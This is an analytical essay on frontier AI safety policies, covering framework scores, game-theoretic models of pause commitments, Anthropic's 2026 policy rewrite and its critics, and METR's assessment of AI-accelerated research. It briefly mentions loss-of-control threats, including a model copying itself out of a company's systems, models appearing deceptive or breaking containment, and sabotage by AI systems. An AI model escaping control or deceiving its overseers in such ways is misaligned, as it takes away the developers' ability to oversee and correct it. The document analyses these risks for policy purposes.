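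Anthropic left a similar gap. In its 2025 policy, it listed thresholds above those for ASL-3 and expected them to require ASL-4 protections, but it had not yet written the ASL-4 standard. Waiting avoids definitions that soon go out of date, as Anthropic had argued in 2023, but a developer that has not chosen its measures will need more time to put them in place. Under the earlier formula for a safety buffer, the developer should therefore stop further below the danger at the levels it has planned for least.

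By November 2026, OpenAI was organising its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. This fills in some of the missing detail, but it describes current practice and doesn't commit OpenAI to a standard for its next model.

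### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

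Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies lacking measures that others have already written. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, at 75% to 20%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

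Many of the frameworks' weaknesses concerned what happens after a threshold is reached. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who could make or veto the decision. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them. Measures against loss of control were especially thin, and companies typically described research they hoped to do instead.

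The scores have limitations. All the researchers worked at SaferAI when they did the study, and they compared companies with an ideal framework taken from earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos. They measured whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a company would score well for detailed promises it ignored and badly if its strong practices were unwritten. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, so the 34% doesn't describe its current policy. Even so, the low scores for specificity fit what happened with Astra, where outsiders could not tell from the framework what adequate safeguards would look like.

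Even a more detailed framework could leave each company planning alone. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and assume that prevention will work. They contain few plans for how developers, cloud providers, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would respond together if it failed. For instance, if a model copied itself out of a company's systems but could not improve itself, nobody would know in advance who should cut off its computing power or whom to warn. Mengesha notes that when the frameworks mention other developers, they sometimes do so to allow lower safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without them.

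Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits if companies can respond together, but the burden falls on those that slow down or keep staff and equipment on standby. Public plans also reduce a company's freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. Other fields have dealt with this by assigning duties beforehand. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

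The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file an if-then plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans, then test the plans in drills. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power. An organisation could also post a bond that it would lose if its declared trigger was met and it failed to act.

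The bond would make a company lose money if it broke its promise, which none of the voluntary frameworks does. It would also give companies more reason to dispute the wording of the trigger, and somebody would have to rule on whether the condition had been met. Mengesha does not expect the registry to guarantee cooperation but thinks that disclosure alone might substantially improve it. The participants could keep the detailed plans confidential among themselves. Companies would then be more willing to file them, but the public could not compare what companies promised with what they did.

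## Why commitments weaken when they begin to cost something

Without a bond like the one Mengesha proposes, a company needs some other reason to keep its rule, and its reasons tend to be weakest when the trigger is met. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In AI, the fullest example is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

### Time inconsistency

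Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to live. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, and the government would never have to refuse them a dam. But people can see that once houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them, so they build there anyway and the government then builds the dams. Economists call the no-dams policy time-inconsistent because it was the best one to promise but no longer the best one to carry out once the houses were built.

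Nobody in this example learned anything new or made a mistake. The promise was useful only for influencing where people built, and people had already built by the time the government had to keep it.

A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose the promise brings a company benefits worth 3, such as new recruits and goodwill from regulators, and there is a 20% chance that it will later require a pause that loses the company 10. The expected loss is 2, so the promise is worth making. If the pause comes due, however, the company already has its 3 and must choose between losing 10 and breaking its word. If breaking its word loses it only 4 in reputation, it will do that. Having to forfeit a bond worth more than 6 as well would make pausing the better choice. These figures leave out the harm that a pause would prevent, because most of that harm would fall on other people.

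Kydland and Prescott favoured rules that are hard to change quickly. They suggested, for instance, that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after a two-year delay. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the company's policy, but there is no waiting period. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

### A game with two developers

Competition gives a developer another reason to abandon its rule. Suppose two developers have promised to pause at the same threshold, and both have reached it. They compete for a market worth 10, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one abandons the rule, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each developer therefore gains 4 by abandoning the rule, whatever its rival does. It gets 9 instead of 5 if its rival keeps the rule, and 5 instead of 1 if its rival abandons it.

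Going ahead also creates a risk of catastrophe, which would hurt both developers. Suppose each expects to lose 2 if only one goes ahead and 3 if both do. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B keeps the rule | B abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| **A abandons it** | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by abandoning the rule whatever B does, getting 7 instead of 5 if B keeps it and 2 instead of −1 if B abandons it. The same is true for B, so both abandon the rule and get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each by keeping it.

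Now suppose the developers expect to suffer much more from a catastrophe, losing 6 each if one goes ahead and 7 if both do.

| | B keeps the rule | B abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
| **A abandons it** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps the rule, A now prefers to keep it too. If B abandons it, A still prefers to abandon it, because B has already created most of the risk. Each would keep the rule if it were sure of the other. Let *q* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will keep the rule. Keeping it is better for A when 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) is greater than 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*), which means:

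**Keep the rule when *q* > 0.6**

If each developer is only 50% confident in the other, both will abandon a rule that both would rather keep.

For a developer to keep the rule regardless of what its rival does, going ahead second must add more than 4 to the developer's own expected loss. A company that wants to go ahead therefore has a reason to argue that it would add little to the total risk.

Verification solves the problem in the second table if it makes each developer more than 60% sure that the other will keep the rule. In the first table, if A learns that B has kept the rule, A can get 7 by going ahead. Verification helps there if B can respond quickly. If B would notice within days and go ahead too, A would get 7 briefly and then 2, which is worse than a steady 5. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes such an arrangement, in which developers learn when anyone's model fails a dangerous-capability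 evaluation and all of them pause related work. One version relies on public pressure, another on a collective agreement, and a third on a single auditor that evaluates several developers' models.

A law can change the payoffs directly. In the first table, a fine of more than 3 for abandoning the rule would make keeping it the better choice whatever the other developer did. But if the law bound only A, A would get −1 while B got 7.

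Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits the industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A company that sees little danger and hopes to catch up may prefer a race even to a joint pause it could verify. Verification would then not persuade the company to pause, and only a law could hold it back.

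### How Anthropic's pause commitment loosened

In its 2023 statement welcoming the British government's approach, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. Under version 1.0, if a test triggered the next safety level before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It would resume only if the test proved too cautious or the measures were in place. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

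The commitment survived in later versions, but it became harder to tell when it applied. In 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective computing power, and promised to test its models after every fourfold increase. Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped the sixfold figure because Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. Staff would make a case that a model was far enough from the thresholds instead of using tests specified in advance. A critic in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that this left the decision to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release models.

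Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause. The original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. Under the new clause, which was still in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reasoning was that it would then be adding little to the risk. In 2023, Anthropic had rejected a similar argument, insisting that danger from other companies' models did not make danger from its own acceptable.

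In the second game, the widened clause is a reasonable strategy because it keeps the rule in force unless the other developer abandons it. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether a rival had abandoned the rule.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Instead, Anthropic set out what it would do on its own and what it thought every frontier developer should do.

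| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make far deadlier new weapons | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
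| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or greatly accelerating research | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 |

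Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had activated in 2025, so the changes weakened only its promises about later models. Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI progress. That level of protection is now a recommendation, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a model. Both concern highly capable models, which version 3.0 defines by how much they could speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match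 their precautions and delay its model until it has done so. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. The appendix lets it go ahead in that case, because it may do so unless it has good evidence that it is well in front or that its rivals are being careful. Under the old clause, a lack of evidence left the safeguards in place, since Anthropic kept them unless it concluded that a rival was being dangerous. Version 3.4 keeps the appendix.

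In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover internal models that could add significantly to the risk. Anthropic also promised to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on this comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Outside review was required only for significantly redacted reports on highly capable models.

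### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument was that no single company controls the overall risk. If Anthropic paused while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* had earlier expressed a related doubt, expecting a well-enforced global pause to reduce risk significantly but a pause on only large Western training runs to have more ambiguous effects.

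Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong enough case, and the US government had come to put competitiveness and growth first. The company considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Karnofsky said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have protection against state attackers ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He described an "enormous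 amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

The earlier formula for acting under uncertainty shows how this pressure can affect even an honest judge. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 19, a company should act when the probability of danger exceeds 5%. If the required measure is a long pause and a false alarm does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 34%. A company that judges its own models will therefore want much stronger evidence before triggering a harsh measure than a mild one. It could reduce that pressure by making the measure milder or by letting someone else judge. Anthropic mostly chose the milder measure, though it also began to experiment with outside review.

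Karnofsky concluded that commitments work best when their targets are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 target for resisting jailbreaks united many teams and business partners with otherwise different priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without something like the policy. Preparation for ASL-4 lacked urgency because its goals seemed abstract and out of reach. He compared the new approach to aiming for a personal best in a race instead of a world record.

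He also argued that binding promises can force a company to do things that turn out not to help. He wasn't sure, for example, that preventing weight theft had deserved priority over more general security. He thought an early revision would send a better message than using the escape clause at the last moment. If Anthropic used the clause and nobody became alarmed, other developers would learn that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

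### The critics and GovAI

Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but said Anthropic had still broken a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in the discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, like a sailor tied to a mast. He argued that if the policy had always depended on other companies doing the same, Anthropic could have written that down.

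Anthropic's Evan Hubinger once rebuked a critic who questioned when the company would pause, calling the conditions "very clear". He later told Habryka he had meant that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic could never change them. He also agreed that people should now put less faith in such policies, because they had always depended on becoming regulation. Habryka thinks a company that can change its conditions at any time has not committed to pausing under them.

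Karnofsky answered that he had never seen voluntary pauses as the goal. His 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer did include a sample escape clause that would let a company stop following its commitments if a developer that ignored them was close to building more capable models. He was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of who had promised what and who had relied on it. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more "ironclad" than they were, and called this poor judgement. Because Thomas had little to gain from admitting this, his admission is some of the best evidence that the misunderstanding was not just the critics' fault.

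In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to use it. But he objected that the old escape clause assumed another developer would cross a threshold first, whereas Anthropic was now willing to be first. He also feared that Anthropic would invest less in precautions if it no longer had to stop without them. The threat of public anger had enforced the policy, and he thought Karnofsky was treating that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments. Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost.

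Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. If so, the company had received much of the benefit of its promise before keeping it required any sacrifice, which is what makes such promises time-inconsistent. Thomas partly disagreed about regulation. He said the commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules worked, and that it was useful to discover the problems before anyone had put the rules into law.

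Chris Painter of METR accepted that the methods for assessing risk were falling behind the technology and liked the emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people.

GovAI's assessment began as "rather negative" and became more favourable. Its researchers thought that losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the commitment had made such a release more damaging to its reputation. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They compared three options for the company: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other safeguards. They preferred the last, because relying on the clause would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

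GovAI still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. GovAI added that if the real obstacle was collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. It also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reporting.

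### Escape clauses compared

METR's 2023 account of responsible scaling policies included a sample escape clause, which Karnofsky quotes in his defence of version 3.0. This clause requires much more candour from the company than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI later adopted.

| Clause | When the company may loosen its rule | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model, 2023 | Other developers create unacceptably high risks, and all other ways of preventing them have failed | Tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
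| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm |

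OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's 2025 clause, because outsiders can see a release but usually can't see that a rival is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also has to consider the effect of its own adjustment, but this requirement may not be very demanding if a dangerous system is already available and OpenAI would add little to the risk.

The two clauses could also have triggered each other. If Anthropic had wrongly believed that a rival was about to pass a threshold, it could have released a model with weaker safeguards, and that release could have met OpenAI's condition. Version 3.0 removed this possibility only by making Anthropic's stronger safeguards conditional from the start.

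### Conditions that were met without a pause

A company can also weaken its commitments by moving the thresholds. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online essay, suggests conditions for pausing AI development that someone might have written in 2020: a model appears deceptive or misaligned, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some agency, meaning the ability to act on its own towards a goal. According to the essay, models have now met all of these conditions, or nearly so, and nobody has paused. It calls for developers to act as though they had made those commitments, and to stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place.

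One could object that these would have been bad conditions, since "some degree" of agency would cover ordinary coding assistants and a breakout in a toy example may not indicate much danger in the real world. The essay's author also chose the conditions after seeing what models could do, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would have promised in 2020.

Anthropic's experience offers some support for this reply. Its 2023 policy used early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had listed did not require that level of protection, explaining that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It turned the trigger into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

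But a company could call any condition poorly chosen once a model had met it, so its reasons for a change matter. In 2024, Anthropic argued that the replication threshold was a poor guide to danger. In 2026, it still recommended strong safeguards at the higher thresholds but concluded that it could not promise them unilaterally. The essay's complaint applies much more strongly to the second change, because Anthropic had decided that the safeguards were too burdensome to promise, not that they were unnecessary. A waiting period like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested would give outsiders time to examine such reasons before a weaker rule took effect, though it would also delay fixing real mistakes.

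## A threshold declared met: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic in 2026

Less than nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic declared that it had reached one of its highest thresholds, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The old policy would have required security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not have ready without stopping or nearly stopping development. Under the new policy, Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

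### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Examples of such fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, where AI systems are probably strongest.

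Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it determines that either of these conditions holds:

1. Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the baseline rate, and the automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continued, would lead to even greater acceleration.

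Progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baseline rates. The first is the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The second is the pace it would expect now without such help. For example, if better training methods alone would have made progress 20% faster than the historical rate, the overall pace would have to reach 2.4 times that rate (2 × 1.2).

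Doubling the pace also takes more than doubling each year's growth. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years' progress takes one year, so effective computing power grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to become. Suppose that computing power still grows only threefold a year. Algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest, and since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

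**Rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)**

With no extra computing power for experiments, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that researchers would at first need to be four to nine times as fast. She raises this to perhaps ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. She calls her estimate very uncertain, but even half of it would make this a late trigger, because AI would have transformed daily research work well before anyone could observe that overall progress had doubled.

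The word "expect" partly makes up for this by letting Anthropic declare the threshold met based on a forecast. It also makes the declaration harder to check, because outsiders can't compare a private forecast with published scores as they could an observed trend.

Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, acknowledging in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, a large AI-driven speed-up in research doesn't count if other factors slow research enough that the overall pace stays the same or falls, because the two influences might keep cancelling each other out. This narrowed the threshold a week before 15 July, the date by which METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed it. But in November, Anthropic declared the threshold met under the narrower wording.

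### An estimate just below two

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how people used the models. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It criticised the survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. It asked for more leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before the overall pace of progress does.

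The August report used such indicators. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), they pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its own models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR read, than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of the acceleration just below two in the private version, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that it was "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative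 to the public than "less than two".

The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But the difference of 0.03 was much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and readers of the public version could reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. METR's judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July was also cautious. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

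How much this disagreement matters depends on what the rule says about doubtful cases. Suppose the researchers who thought the threshold probably hadn't been crossed still gave a 30% chance that it had. Under the 5% cut-off from the earlier example of false alarms and missed dangers, Anthropic should have acted in July. The precautionary rule in version 2.2 of its policy would also have supported acting then. Under version 3.4, however, the threshold counts as met only when Anthropic determines that it is.

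### METR's estimate from inside the company

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, along with its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. For the assessment, METR's staff interviewed Anthropic employees and, between 12 August and 29 October, examined the company's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

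| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The estimates apply to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely they track real-world usefulness. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The best models also already answer most of the test questions correctly, which leaves less room for the scores to show further gains.

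METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers did describe "signs of life". Anthropic therefore seemed much closer to meeting the acceleration condition than to replacing its research staff.

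Even the acceleration condition is hard to settle with these numbers. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compared the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. METR's central estimate of the current pace is about twice that earlier pace.

The other baseline is more demanding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Some of the remaining speed-up probably came from better methods. For example, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time. If Anthropic would have sped up somewhat even without AI, its current pace is less than double what it would otherwise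 have been. The policy requires progress to be double both baselines, so METR's central estimates fall a little short, although their range of uncertainty easily includes the threshold.

The threshold also requires a trend likely to produce further acceleration, which a single jump would not show. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and thought it fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump alone, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who relied on released models would have missed part of the acceleration and could have argued that there had been only a jump.

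### Why the evidence arrives late

Dprkay's numbers also show why a change of pace is hard to see at first. Dprkay put the recent trend at 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, progress used to be about 15 points a year, and the faster trend pulls ahead of the old one by a little over one point a month. But two pairs of scores that seemed to come from different versions of the same model were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. It would take about six weeks of faster progress to exceed that gap, and considerably longer to be confident that the trend had changed.

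A benchmark score also comes long after the research begins, because researchers must first have the ideas, train the model and test it. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by mid-July, it took almost four months to declare it. At double the earlier pace, the company would have made progress in that time that used to take nearly eight months.

Leading indicators, such as how much work staff hand over to AI, can give an earlier warning, but people disagree more about how to interpret them. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

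### What the public could not see

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing several key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The threshold depends partly on whether the acceleration is likely to continue, which outsiders can't judge without the information on bottlenecks. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

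Secrecy is easier to defend for this threshold than for most others. If Anthropic published exactly how AI was speeding up its research, its competitors might speed up too, and the threshold is partly meant to guard against a faster race. But a company could use the same argument to hide embarrassing evidence, so the public needs someone independent to judge the redactions.

METR partly filled that role, within limits it disclosed. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

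The timing made the findings especially sensitive. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever. On 12 September, during METR's assessment, Amodei had also called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

### A determination in a share prospectus

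A company offering shares to the public must describe the risks to investors in a prospectus. Anthropic filed three versions in just over two weeks, and Zinner traced how the wording changed.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added in a new version that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

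Anthropic's newest released model was Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card (the document describing a model's abilities and safety tests) was dated the day before. According to the card, Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, but it was uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff.

The two documents are compatible, because a company can expect unfinished models to accelerate its research even if its newest released model falls short. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's list of what it could not publish includes forecasts for future models, so the public has almost none of the evidence that matters most to the determination.

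Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. A company can face lawsuits if it leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to disclose its determination there. Its safety policy created no comparable pressure. The policy does set a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis when Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but a determination about future models doesn't clearly trigger it.

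Allowing a forecast to count has the advantage of earlier disclosure. Anthropic did not have to wait for a finished model to confirm the trend, and it acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. But it had not decided what would follow, and said in the same filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A contingency rule should make most of those decisions before anyone declares the trigger met.

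### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage, which gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January.

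Starting training later will probably delay the model's general release, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the delay as a postponed release. But postponing training is a stronger precaution than postponing only the release. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it for its own research, which is the main concern with this threshold, and someone could steal the model's weights.

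Amodei said the reason for the delay was that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He denied that a safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had also assigned dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Nolan, it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

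Another measure applies more directly to AI-accelerated research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. This would interrupt the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. In his essay, Amodei called the wait a small first step and proposed a law with a much longer one.

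### Did the rule require the delay?

The policy does not list a delay among the steps Anthropic itself will take at this threshold. GovAI summarised the commitment as a promise to pursue the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In October, before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic declared that it had met one of those goals, on finding jailbreaks.

The appendix on competitors requires a delay in two situations, and neither seems to have applied. Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, because Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial delay on the grounds that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also did not claim, when he announced the delay, to have strong evidence that Anthropic's competitors had contained catastrophic risk.

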